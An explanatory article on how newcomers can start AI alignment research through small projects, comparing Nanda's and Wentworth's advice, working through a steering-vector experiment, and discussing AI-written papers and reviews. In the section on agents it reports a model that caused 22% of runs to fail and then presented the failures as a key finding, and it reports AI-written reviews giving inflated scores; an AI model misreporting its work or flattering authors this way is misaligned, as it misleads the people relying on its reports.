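# "Don't wait for permission": starting in AI alignment with small projects instead of long reading

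## What the advice says, and how Nanda's and Wentworth's versions differ

AI alignment research, part of the wider field of AI safety, is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are very capable. Researchers work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and some work alone on grants. Their methods range from experiments on existing language models to theory about what it means for a system to have goals. Much of the published advice for beginners comes from one experimental branch, mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, not just its inputs and outputs.

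Anyone can run an experiment on a model with public weights or post an argument on a forum. Yet many newcomers wait for something that feels like permission, such as a doctorate, a finished course, a fellowship place or a senior researcher's approval. Two programs, MATS and ARENA, come up often in these discussions. MATS is a selective fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months of research. ARENA is a program and free online curriculum that teaches the engineering skills used in AI safety research through coding exercises.

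"Don't wait for permission" summarizes a common view, and no particular person coined it. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said something similar on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, when he told listeners that "you can just do things". *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a forum post from late 2025, is closer to the phrase. It advises readers to work out what needs doing and do it, without waiting for a fellowship or an employer to approve. A commenter described the post's intended reader as someone who wants to help and has time to spare, but feels they need permission.

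The advice not to wait for permission is about starting a first project, which mostly doesn't depend on somebody else's decision, unlike getting a salary, a grant or a MATS place.

### Reasons for starting before one feels ready

JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, argues that a newcomer who spends six months on a failed alignment project leaves the field no better or worse off than if they had spent the time learning more mathematics and programming. That study would produce nothing anyone else would want to see, and nobody would mind; programming students rewrite standard sorting algorithms all the time. But the newcomer whose project failed has practised planning and running research, and will probably manage the next attempt better.

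The comparison relies on Hepburn's preference for just-in-time learning, which means learning a technique when a project needs it, not in advance. Hepburn recalls reading machine learning papers that seemed to make sense until Hepburn tried to use the techniques. This is one person's experience, and the comparison depends heavily on it. If beginners learn much less from a struggling project than from a good course, the six months are not equal.

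Hepburn still wants people to read, but they should expect to get distracted and write down questions instead of summaries. A question they keep returning to becomes the project. If no source explains something clearly, writing the explanation is already a small contribution.

Nanda gives much the same advice in *how to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), which limits preliminary study to a month before starting small projects. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning its basics, Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS group are new to the subject and spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects this to teach them more about whether the work suits them than reading many papers would. He made an exception for people whose main concern is which research would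 do the most good, since they would learn little about that from a weekend of experiments. He also described the trap of obsessing over the optimal thing to do and never doing anything, which another reader recognised as a habit of following links from one article to the next and changing plans each time.

A finished project can also stand in for some of the credentials that people wait for. Nanda, whose only degree is an undergraduate one, told 80,000 Hours that a paper is a "portable credential", meaning that good work counts whether the person did it in a famous laboratory or alone. He sees a doctorate as a place to learn, and to leave when something better turns up. He persuaded one of his hires, Josh Engels, to leave a PhD a few years early. But he also says that doctorates often give more freedom than industry jobs, and so can suit people who want to set new research agendas. He admits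 that busy people rely on shortcuts and are more likely to spend time on work from a prestigious laboratory. An unknown author may therefore struggle to get a paper read, which makes it less useful as a credential.

Some people know all this and still don't start. Nanda counts himself among them by temperament, and treats acting as a skill that a perfectionist can practise. In *Mini Blog Post 3* (2020), he wrote that he would notice a problem in his life for a long time without ever asking what to do about it. His remedy was to stop asking whether a decision was right and ask which choice would make him more the sort of person who acts. Most everyday choices matter little, so a wrong one does little harm and still builds the habit. *Mini Blog Post 21* adds other techniques: setting a five-minute timer for a task that feels overwhelming, setting a deadline that a friend is counting on, and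 treating a project as a way to gain a skill or information, so that it is useful even if it fails. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overcome his own reluctance to act by challenging himself to write a blog post a day for a month. He advises saying yes to intimidating things, provided the downside is fairly low.

Joe Rogero, who has helped teach several AI safety courses, holds advising calls with people who have taken two or three courses and ask which to take next. Rogero's answer is often "none". Rogero (2026), in *We do not live by course alone*, tells them to pick a topic that suits them, set a deadline in weeks instead of months, and make something. The example is a short memo, written in about a month of part-time work, on whether investigators could use publicly available information to help enforce the EU's AI Act. It is a slightly awkward example because the memo began as the final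 project of an AI safety course, so perhaps Rogero is not objecting to courses that end in a project.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* adds an argument from the job market. It describes about seven months spent mainly on applications while the number of competing applicants kept rising. It recommends instead finding people already working on a problem one cares about and offering them specific help. An organiser known as plex reported handing over an entire organisation, the one that runs the aisafety.com resources, to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while.

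All of these people speak from their own experience, which mostly turned out well. Nanda attributes his rise mostly to luck, since he joined a tiny field just before it grew, when a person could very quickly become one of its most experienced members. That part of his story is no guide for someone joining a crowded field.

### What Wentworth asks for

John Wentworth offers similar encouragement but adds much more to it. His guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), is for people who want to support themselves on grants and set their own agenda. He thinks the field suits them because it has no agreed framework. He compares it to optics before Newton, an example from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because they shared no body of belief to build on. In his view, alignment therefore needs people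 who aren't committed to the approaches of its senior researchers.

Wentworth says a PhD is not required. He never went to graduate school, and he knows a few people who think that less than a full undergraduate degree can be enough. Since nobody yet knows the right mix of background knowledge, he says someone with a broad technical education should "take a stab at the problem" and see how it goes. But he assumes that most readers will need roughly graduate-level knowledge, however they get it, and mentions that his own undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD program. He also wrote a study guide of technical topics for people still at school or university, reasoning that more knowledge gives them more tools to use later.

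A commenter in the seventh year of a PhD cautioned that only the first couple of years of a doctorate build broad knowledge. After that the student specialises, and the commenter's own thesis was unlikely to have any bearing on alignment. People can gain graduate-level knowledge without finishing the degree, and waiting to finish can delay their start in alignment by years.

Wentworth also expects newcomers to read a lot, both to find out which strategies have already failed and to learn enough of the field's vocabulary to explain their own. He advises them to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He quotes the researcher Adam Shimi, who says that people who set out in a direction nobody has tried usually end up in the most obvious direction, which everybody has tried. Wentworth himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He says someone whose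 background is programming and some machine learning should still write up an idea that seems new, but shouldn't be surprised if it isn't.

The guide centres on two questions, "What are the most important problems in your field", meaning alignment and agency, and then "How are you going to solve them?" These are Wentworth's version of the Hamming questions, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked chemists at lunch at Bell Labs what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he would ask which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were working on anything else.

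In a separate exercise, *Research Hamming Questions*, he has people set a timer for at least two minutes and write down their answers. They then approach the question from other angles by asking what the field would have achieved if it were perfect, what it cannot yet measure, and which concept seems central even though nobody has defined it properly.

In 2021 Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer the Hamming questions got funding. He called good answers roughly sufficient for a grant, but not necessary. He thought an unknown applicant's most likely route to a grant was to publish writing online that showed an understanding of the problem and a real strategy. So newcomers who follow Wentworth's advice don't wait for permission either, but they do a lot of thinking in public before asking for money. Wentworth himself left a data science job in late 2018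 and got his first grant about a year later. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew the goal from the start would need a few months to get one.

Steven Byrnes, now often cited as an example of the independent route, described his modest start in a comment. In 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, hoping at best to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He prepared an introductory talk and gave it once. His first original ideas turned out to be bad, but he had different ones and blogged about them for about a year before applying for a grant. The fund rejected his application but gave him advice, and some months later another funder who had seen the application made him an offer. Wentworth included Byrnes's story in the guide to show that other paths exist.

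Wentworth expects newcomers to start with bad ideas. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent methods for machines to infer human goals from behaviour, and his own first idea was one of these. He had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most people then need about five years to reach something plausibly useful. He thought they could get there much faster by looking for flaws in their own plans, ideally with a group of peers doing the same. He had trained about a dozen people through MATS that summer and estimated that the training saved the typical participant around three years.

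Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed about the ideas. He thought they were reasonable directions but too broad, each an entire research topic and not yet a plan. Radford Neal worried that newcomers who hear an expert dismiss an idea may never notice when the expert is wrong. Wentworth replied that he gives his trainees very little feedback on the substance of their ideas for that reason. If Hubinger is right, a beginner with a "bad idea" may only need to pick out a small part of it to work on, which would take much less than five years.

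### Where the two versions part

Nanda's and Wentworth's advice is hard to follow at the same time. Nanda tells beginners not to stress about having the perfect project or the quality of the research. When one asked how to tell a new question from an obvious one, he recommended not caring about that yet and learning how to do anything at all. Wentworth says the most common mistake among people entering the field is probably having no model of its main bottlenecks or of how their work would address them.

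The two versions differ partly because they concern different kinds of work. Nanda's advice rests on how quickly each skill gets feedback. A researcher can learn within minutes or hours whether code works and within days or weeks whether an experiment was well designed, but learning whether the whole project was a good idea may take months. Research taste, the ability to judge such things in advance, therefore develops slowly, and Nanda suggests that beginners rely on a mentor's taste or make a modest extension to an existing paper. A theorist in a field without an agreed framework has no code to run and can take a long time to notice that a question was badly chosen. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth warns against spending several years on clever ways around the hard parts of the problem. He sees some value in watching naive ideas fail, mostly because the failures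 show where the hard parts are.

Yet theory has quick exercises too. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by a researcher who writes as TsviBT, concerns work about as far from Nanda's experiments as any in the field. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) TsviBT recommends reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment but not much else, because nobody has written down the understanding that a newcomer needs. The newcomer should instead invent a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI, find the fundamental reason it can't work, and repeat this perhaps five times, then come back for more. This gives fast feedback through argument, as Nanda's projects do through running code. It also trains judgement about problems, which Nanda leaves until later.

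Wentworth applies his principles to experiments on trained networks as well as to theory. He warns against cataloguing patterns in those experiments without an explanation of what one is looking for.

Timing explains more of the difference. Nanda wants people to set importance aside for only a few weeks, then choose projects with more care. His own team does consider importance, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes its move towards work chosen for its effect on safety. Wentworth is writing for people about to ask for a full-time income, as Byrnes pointed out in a comment under the guide. Byrnes thought the remark about bottlenecks made sense for people seeking grants, but that someone just starting to dabble obviously won't have a good model of the field.

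Nanda and Wentworth still disagree about how judgement develops. Nanda thinks research taste comes more easily once the other skills are in place. Wentworth expects people who concentrate on the details of one approach to mature more slowly than people who keep arguing about whether it is the right approach. Nanda has supervised about 50 people, whom he selected, and Wentworth bases his estimate on a dozen people from one summer. Neither had a comparison group that did the opposite, so a beginner has no strong reason to treat either view as settled. A beginner can do the small project and also spend an hour on the Hamming questions, which adds little time.

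For the most theoretical work, it is hard to tell who should even try. A reader of the "Abstract advice" post observed that the potential to contribute may be invisible to the field and to the person who has it. TsviBT agreed, and pointed to a proposal to pay newcomers for one to four years of original investigation, which would be expensive but is the obvious way to test someone's ability. TsviBT had also suggested to about ten people that they spend five hours a week thinking from scratch alongside a job, a cheaper option, but didn't know whether it had worked for any of them.

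### People the advice fits badly

A commenter objected to Hepburn that some people hold back too little, such as someone who attempts a project in deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) when they would have done better to take *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a standard introduction, first. Readers may not know whether they hold back too little or too much. Another commenter replied that just-in-time learning covers this case, because the beginner would try the project, find it far too hard, and then have a reason to take the course, though they conceded that such a start can be demoralising. The objector liked just-in-time learning in general, but pointed out that a course at least tries to present things in the right order. Hepburn compared advice to medicine, some of which is safe for nearly everyone and some of which is not, and would still have people in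 doubt begin with the harder thing and fall back if necessary. That seems right when falling back loses only a week, but it is less convincing when the beginner can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

Nanda himself warned on the podcast that different people need different, sometimes opposite, advice, and that people tend to believe they need more of whatever they already do too much of. A habitual reader will feel that one more course is the responsible choice, and someone with four abandoned projects will like the advice to "just do things".

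The other objection concerns money and standing. Mahdi, a commenter on Rogero's post with 22 years in the technology industry, argued that the advice presumes a privileged reader. Mahdi said that making anything takes time many people can't spare, and that the few organisations that control the funding and decide whose work counts will ignore an outsider's project however good it is. Rogero accepted the point about time and said that people who are barely getting by shouldn't force themselves. Rogero conceded much less on gatekeeping, claiming to have seen many good people change things through work done on their own time, and to have taken direction from a high school dropout. Mahdi asked for the name of one person without connections who had changed how the field's money or opportunities are controlled. A first project needs to achieve much less than that, though Rogero's general assurance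 doesn't provide such an example. Nanda's remark about prestigious laboratories suggests that Mahdi is at least partly right about who gets read.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* addresses its advice only to people with a sufficient financial safety net. One commenter said people need a cushion of at least six months beyond the time they plan to use. Another noted that lobbying and policy work are hard to start without contacts and credentials, and that uninformed attempts can do harm. Several distinguished leaving a job from using one's evenings, and one of them estimated that most people can find four to eight hours a week.

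## From the first lessons to a finished small project

Nanda's September 2025 guide lays out a three-stage timetable for starting early. He wrote it for mechanistic interpretability, where a beginner can run a useful experiment on a small model in minutes, and he says it isn't the only right way to learn.

### The three stages

The first stage covers the basics and lasts at most a month, by which Nanda means about 200 hours of work. He allows part-time learners longer, but at eight hours a week, 200 hours takes almost six months, which is a long time to go without a project. Someone with only evenings free should probably cover less material and still finish within a month.

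Nanda assumes the learner knows some Python and introductory machine learning. The learner then studies linear algebra, which he thinks matters far more here than any other mathematics, and writes a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch. A few chosen ARENA exercises teach the standard techniques. One is activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether those values carry some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. The learner may look anything up, but should be able to code each technique on a small model and explain it correctly to a friend. Nanda wants learners to read at least one paper closely, skim most of the others, and write code from the start. He warns that they won't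 feel finished after a month, but says they should move on anyway.

The second stage is two to four weeks of mini-projects, throwaway exercises of one to five days each. A typical one repeats a key result from a published paper and then extends it a little. For example, a beginner could check on a newer model the finding that a single direction in a model's internal values largely controls whether it refuses a request. Other mini-projects start from something odd, such as a model trained to hide a secret word, which the beginner tries to find by every available method. Nanda advises against anything that needs a lot of computing power. Novelty and a polished write-up don't matter yet, but he asks for at least an hour of review after each project, on what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently.

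In the third stage, the work grows into research sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the researcher reviews the work again and decides whether to continue. The default is to change direction unless the project looks really promising, so a project becomes long only if the researcher decides several times to continue it. Writing up results and finding one's own questions now matter. Nanda suggests setting aside an hour to list at least 20 ideas, then scoring each out of ten. A beginner with a mentor can ask the mentor to score the list separately, then discuss the largest disagreements with them. For the best few ideas, Nanda suggests asking how surprising it would be if a month of work turned up nothing interesting.

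### Why the fast skills come first

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a new researcher is a bit like a neural network in training, whose intuitions improve with plenty of good data. Some skills provide much more data than others. In a month of full-time work, a beginner might run several hundred pieces of code and a few dozen experiments, and finish perhaps seven mini-projects, but they couldn't learn in that time whether even one large project was worth doing. Someone who starts by trying to choose an important question is therefore practising the skill with the slowest feedback, and gets little practice at the others.

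A beginner can avoid that wait by borrowing a question from a mentor or a paper. Wentworth would want a reason the question matters, but a three-day exercise doesn't need one. Someone who tries to reproduce a published result also knows what answer to expect, and a different answer usually means there is a bug.

Fast feedback isn't always right, however. A beginner learns within minutes whether code runs, but may need much longer to learn whether it computes the right thing. Nanda points out that a faulty machine learning program often performs badly without giving an error message. He says people learn only slowly to spot both subtle bugs and results that seem to support a claim but don't.

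### Exploring, understanding and distilling

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides the work after choosing a problem into three phases, each with its own goal.

Exploring means gaining information before having a clear hypothesis. Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan, and feel they are failing without them. In interpretability, this phase often takes more than half the project. The researcher reads the model's outputs, changes the prompt, plots the data in several ways, and prefers many quick experiments to one careful one.

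Nanda's guide sets limits so that exploring doesn't become aimless. Beginners who have learned nothing in two hours should try another approach. After two or three dead ends, they can drop the problem and pick a new one. Before any experiment that takes more than half an hour, they should consider whether they could learn as much from something quicker. The limits are looser for the longer projects of the third stage, where they should try a new approach after five hours without learning anything and seriously consider a new project after two days. He also warns against changing ideas so often that one never learns how to get unstuck.

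Understanding starts once there is a hypothesis that evidence could count against. The aim is to test it, mostly by trying to show that it is false. Nanda suggests spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be wrong and then turning the list into experiments. A good experiment gives different results depending on which explanation is correct. He says he often finds one by imagining that the hypothesis is true and working out what else would have to be true.

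Distilling means reducing the work to a few claims that other people can check, with the evidence for them and its limits. Researchers often have to return to an earlier phase while doing this, because writing tends to reveal gaps that nobody noticed during the experiments.

### One project, start to finish

One small exercise for the first stage in Nanda's guide is to test whether adding a particular set of numbers inside a language model makes it write happier text. With proper controls, this becomes a good mini-project.

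GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, runs on a laptop. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, and each of its 12 layers reads the list and adds to its values. Researchers call the list the residual stream and the values activations. A list of numbers is also a vector, which has a length and a direction. A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change what the model writes.

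The beginner asks a stronger model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at a middle layer. Averaging over the tokens of a prompt gives one vector per prompt, h₁ to h₃₂ for the happy prompts and s₁ to s₃₂ for the sad ones. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₃₂) / 32 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₃₂) / 32

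Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being English sentences, should mostly cancel out. Then, as the model continues some neutral opening like "The train arrived at", the beginner replaces the activations x at that layer with

x′ = x + c × v

where c is the strength of the push. Another model rates each continuation for happiness, say from 1 to 10, without knowing how the beginner produced it.

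Nanda also advises beginners to leave the first token of a prompt out of the averages, because its activations are often unusually large and strange. He recommends trying many values of c, since the model's behaviour depends heavily on it.

Exploring here means reading the continuations at several strengths before trusting any rating. The text may become more cheerful, or it may just repeat the word "happy". If nothing changes at any strength, the most likely cause is a bug, because Nanda expects the ratings to rise.

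If they do rise, there is a hypothesis to attack: the direction of v makes the text happier. The obvious rival explanation is that any push of that size would have done the same, perhaps because disturbed text is odd and the rating model takes oddness for high spirits. To test this, the beginner draws a vector u of 768 random numbers and rescales it to the length of v:

r = u × |v| / |u|

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The lengths have to match because a longer vector disturbs the model more, whatever its direction. The beginner then repeats the experiment with r in place of v.

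The average ratings in this table are invented. They show two ways the experiment could turn out.

| Strength c | Outcome A: happiness vector | Outcome A: random vector | Outcome B: happiness vector | Outcome B: random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Outcome A supports the hypothesis because ratings climb with the happiness vector and hardly move with the random one. Outcome B counts against it because the random vector raises ratings as much as the happiness vector, which takes them from 5.1 to 6.4. Without the random vector as a control, that increase would look like a modest success.

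At strength 0 nothing has been added, so those two numbers come from separate batches of ordinary text and differ only by chance. A gap of 0.2 elsewhere in the table therefore means very little. At strength 8 the text is incoherent with either vector, and someone who tried only that strength would wrongly conclude that steering fails. A more careful version would use several random vectors, since a single one could be unusual.

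Researchers have made this mistake in published work. Nanda describes RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked through a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector only had to be large enough to break the model.

Even outcome A has other possible explanations. If the happy prompts contain more exclamation marks, or are mostly about holidays, v may represent punctuation or subject matter rather than mood. The beginner can write new prompts in matched pairs, such as "She read the letter and smiled" and "She read the letter and wept", and see whether the effect remains. To claim that the method is useful, they would also have to compare it with putting a cheerful sentence in the prompt.

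The write-up can then be half a page. Its claim might be that, in GPT-2 Small, adding this vector at moderate strengths makes continuations of neutral openings happier than random vectors of equal length do. It should include the full table and some continuations picked at random, because hand-picked ones would make the effect look stronger than it is.

### How projects go wrong

The steering project takes a few days, but many beginners never run anything like it. Nanda says that people from academic backgrounds often spend months reading papers before they write any code. A sign of this is that their notes pile up without any plots or failed experiments. Beginners who search for a perfect topic make a new plan each week and have no results from the last one. Nanda's answer is that better ideas will come from working on a mediocre project.

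A failing idea is harder to recognise while working on it, because the person is working hard and producing results. One sign is that they make a new excuse for every disappointing experiment and never change the hypothesis. In the steering project, that might mean trying a seventh layer and a third rating model after the random vector has matched the happiness vector twice. Nanda describes people grasping for a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing, and says he would think better of a well-analysed negative one. He considers pressing his MATS trainees to change direction one of the most useful things he does for them. People working alone have no one to do this, so they have good reason to schedule the review before the sprint begins.

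Nanda observes that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they have learned to doubt bad ones. He doesn't think this does much harm in a mini-project, and he finds it instructive to pursue an exciting idea once or twice and discover that it was wrong. He also treats excitement as a warning, since most true results are dull and many false ones are exciting. Before the next experiment, a beginner can write down which result would change their mind. If they can't name one, they have probably stopped testing the idea.

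### What AI agents change

Nanda advises people who want to learn to write the code themselves and use AI only as a tutor. He says people who just need a result, and will never build on the code, can have an agent write it. He also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing them, in case the agent's code has a bug.

The rule has held up better than his list of tools, which he expected to become outdated quickly. The list includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models have replaced all three. He also told 80,000 Hours that language models were good at junior-level work but quite bad at matching experts, which is no longer generally true.

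In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well, a skill that Nanda expects beginners to learn slowly. They built eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model read the report and decided what to do next. They also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, which roughly means it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, but the whole 95% interval (1.15 to 4.37) is above the experts' level. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

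So a beginner can't assume that experiment design will stay a human speciality. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models ready-made problems, each with a quick and reliable score, and did not test how well the models choose problems. When they hid the scoring from two other Claude models on four of the problems, efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas in the best human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. In the steering project, a beginner who skips that measurement could treat a gap of 0.2 as a discovery when it is only noise.

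Humans have a less clear advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any submission from the models or the experts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own daily work, which is messier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for an employee,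 not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

Both sets of results are consistent with models doing very well when they get a score as feedback and less well when they have to judge whether a result means anything. Beginners' projects should therefore give practice in judging whether the setup could have produced the result, what chance alone would produce, and which of ten findings matters. Choosing a problem is also worth practicing, though mini-projects give little opportunity for it. Models are improving fast, and any of these gaps could close within a year or two.

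Agents also weaken part of the case for practising coding first. If an agent can write an experiment in minutes, a beginner can see the results of many more designs in a week and so get faster feedback on experiment design, which is slow to learn. But someone who has never written such code may not notice when the agent averages over the wrong tokens. Neither Epoch AI nor Jaffe and Sherburn studied beginners, so we can only guess how much coding a person needs to do by hand.

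A reasonable compromise is to write the first mini-project or two by hand, then delegate more of the code to an agent. The beginner would still write down the hypothesis, the control and a predicted result before the agent starts. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep thinking between experiments, it also often recorded numerical predictions, along with the conditions under which it would cancel a run. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the interval was wide enough to include no gain. Writing down a prediction takes a minute and lets a beginner test their judgment with every experiment.

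## Low-quality research and how a beginner can avoid adding to it

An AI agent that runs a beginner's experiments can also write them up, with an abstract, figures and references, even if the beginner understands none of it. This adds to an older worry that encouraging beginners leads to weak research. A weak paper now takes little effort to produce, but somebody still has to read it closely to find out that it is weak. When NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, banned AI-written text from its track for position papers, the organisers argued that such text "externalises the cost of verifying that work". If thousands of newcomers start early and publish whatever they have, volunteer reviewers will have to do most of that checking, and good work will be harder to find. Careful beginners will also lose readers, because people with too much to read choose authors they already know.

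The people producing these papers may not learn much either. The organisers of ICLR, another large conference, warn that AI systems can generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who can't understand or verify the main claims. Someone could submit five such papers and still have no practice at noticing a bug. In September 2026 the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) described an editor's attempt to discuss ten submissions with their authors, most of whom couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor had picked papers already headed for rejection without review, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

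### What happened at one workshop

The most relevant numbers come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held alongside the big machine learning conferences. In 2026, the workshop's program chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, published an analysis of all three editions. They ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram splits a text into chunks of a few hundred words and estimates the probability that each contains AI writing. The chairs flagged each chunk with a probability above 0.75 and scored each paper by its percentage of flagged chunks.

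Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801 in two years. The share of papers with a single author rose from about 9% to 24%. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper in the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Single-author papers and papers from these repeat first authors both looked more AI-written than average.

In 2026 the chairs rejected 59 papers before review. They used the detector and an automatic check for invented references to find suspicious papers, then read each one. They rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrications, and many confusing papers still went to review. Although the chairs are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

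Over 90% of the top-rated papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written, and the rejected papers were the most heavily AI-written. These results could mean that people who have AI write their papers also tend to do weaker research, or that reviewers mark papers down when the prose sounds like a chatbot.

Almost all the reviews read as human-written in 2024, but by 2026 the detector flagged at least one chunk as AI-written in half of them and every chunk in 17%. To control for differences in quality between papers, the chairs then compared reviews of the same paper, using 24 heavily AI-written papers that had each received at least one clearly AI-written review and one clearly human one. The AI-written reviews gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average.

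That is a small sample, and since all 24 papers were AI-written, the comparison can't show whether AI reviewers prefer AI prose or rate all papers generously. Either way, a beginner who submits a paper to get expert feedback may instead get a model's praise and believe it.

### Whether beginners caused the flood

Pangram measures writing style, so it could give a high score to careful research that a model wrote up from good notes, and it would give a low score to a worthless experiment written up by hand. It does seem good at detecting text written by a model. When NeurIPS tried it on 159 papers published before ChatGPT existed, it flagged less than half of the text in each. It also didn't flag permitted edits, such as grammar corrections, though NeurIPS tested those on only ten short passages.

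The workshop analysis also has no data on the authors' experience. Single authors might be beginners, or they might be professors using an agent in their spare time. Even if beginners wrote every additional single-author paper, they would account for only a little over a quarter of the growth. Single-author papers rose from about 13 (9% of 143) to about 190 (24% of 801), which is roughly 180 of the 658 extra submissions.

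Growth in other fields also suggests that advice to alignment newcomers isn't the main cause. arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) put the figure for September 2026 at 40,363 and named AI tools as one cause. Few of those authors would have read a guide to interpretability. But the workshop grew more than fivefold while arXiv roughly doubled, so something about the subject must also have contributed. Mechanistic interpretability is young and popular, and encouragement from people like Nanda may be one reason for that, though nobody has asked the authors whether it influenced them.

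The closest thing to evidence on newcomers comes from ICLR, which looked at the 2026 submissions with no author on its reviewing committee. These made up about 20% of the total. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, though it said many were excellent. Having no author on the committee is a rough sign of inexperience, since established scientists from other fields would also be counted. Only about 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors who submitted several such papers, so a lone beginner with one modest paper was not the typical case.

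### Practising and publishing

A beginner can do a project without publishing it, and the critics worry mostly about publishing. Nanda's mini-projects take up none of reviewers' time because nobody has to see them.

But Nanda later urges people to aim to publish a post, paper or code release that strangers can judge. He says research generally won't matter if no one reads it, and that public work is the best credential for getting a job, a doctorate or a mentor. He also thinks people overestimate the standard for arXiv and workshop papers, and that a project which taught its author something cool is "totally worth turning into a paper". This is probably now the most outdated part of his guide, since he wrote it in September 2025, before the workshop received 801 submissions.

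The incentive to earn a credential brings back some of the problem, because it gives people a reason to write up projects that should have gone unpublished and to make doubtful results sound positive. Nanda's account of hiring suggests a limit to this, though, since he says managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. A finished paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author could do research, but it is much weaker evidence if an AI agent could have produced it. An author's ability to explain why they chose each control is still hard to fake.

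Reputation should also discourage people from publishing junk, but only if they expect to stay in the field. One commenter on the workshop analysis thought that reputation "is not even a concept" for 95% of authors in the new flood of papers. That number is a guess, but reputation doesn't deter anyone who submits several papers in the hope that one gets in.

A beginner can get most of the benefit of public work without using any reviewer's time. Readers can abandon a blog post after one paragraph, but volunteer reviewers have to read a workshop submission to the end. So it makes sense to keep most early projects private, submit papers rarely, and post only the occasional project that somebody else could use, perhaps one out of seven mini-projects in a month.

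### Deciding what to release

Suppose the beginner has finished the happiness-steering project and wonders whether to publish it.

The beginner should first look for earlier work. Nanda says that people in interpretability often repeat earlier work without knowing it, and that they have less excuse now that AI-powered literature searches exist. Here a search would quickly show that steering vectors are a standard technique, so the beginner can't present the method as new. A replication is still respectable if it is openly labelled as one, and TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* include reproducibility studies among the work the journal considers. The beginner should also open every reference, since an AI-powered search can return ones that don't exist.

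The search may also show that interest in the topic has passed. Nanda warns that interpretability has fads that last a year or so, and that newcomers discover them late because they are catching up on old papers. His most recent example is incremental work on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many parts in the hope that people can interpret each one. He criticises papers, including some he worked on, that slightly improve the tool or apply it to some task just to see what happens. He still recommends sparse autoencoders when a project has a separate reason to use them. Working on a fad does no harm in a private exercise, but before writing a paper the beginner should ask someone active in the field whether people still care about the question.

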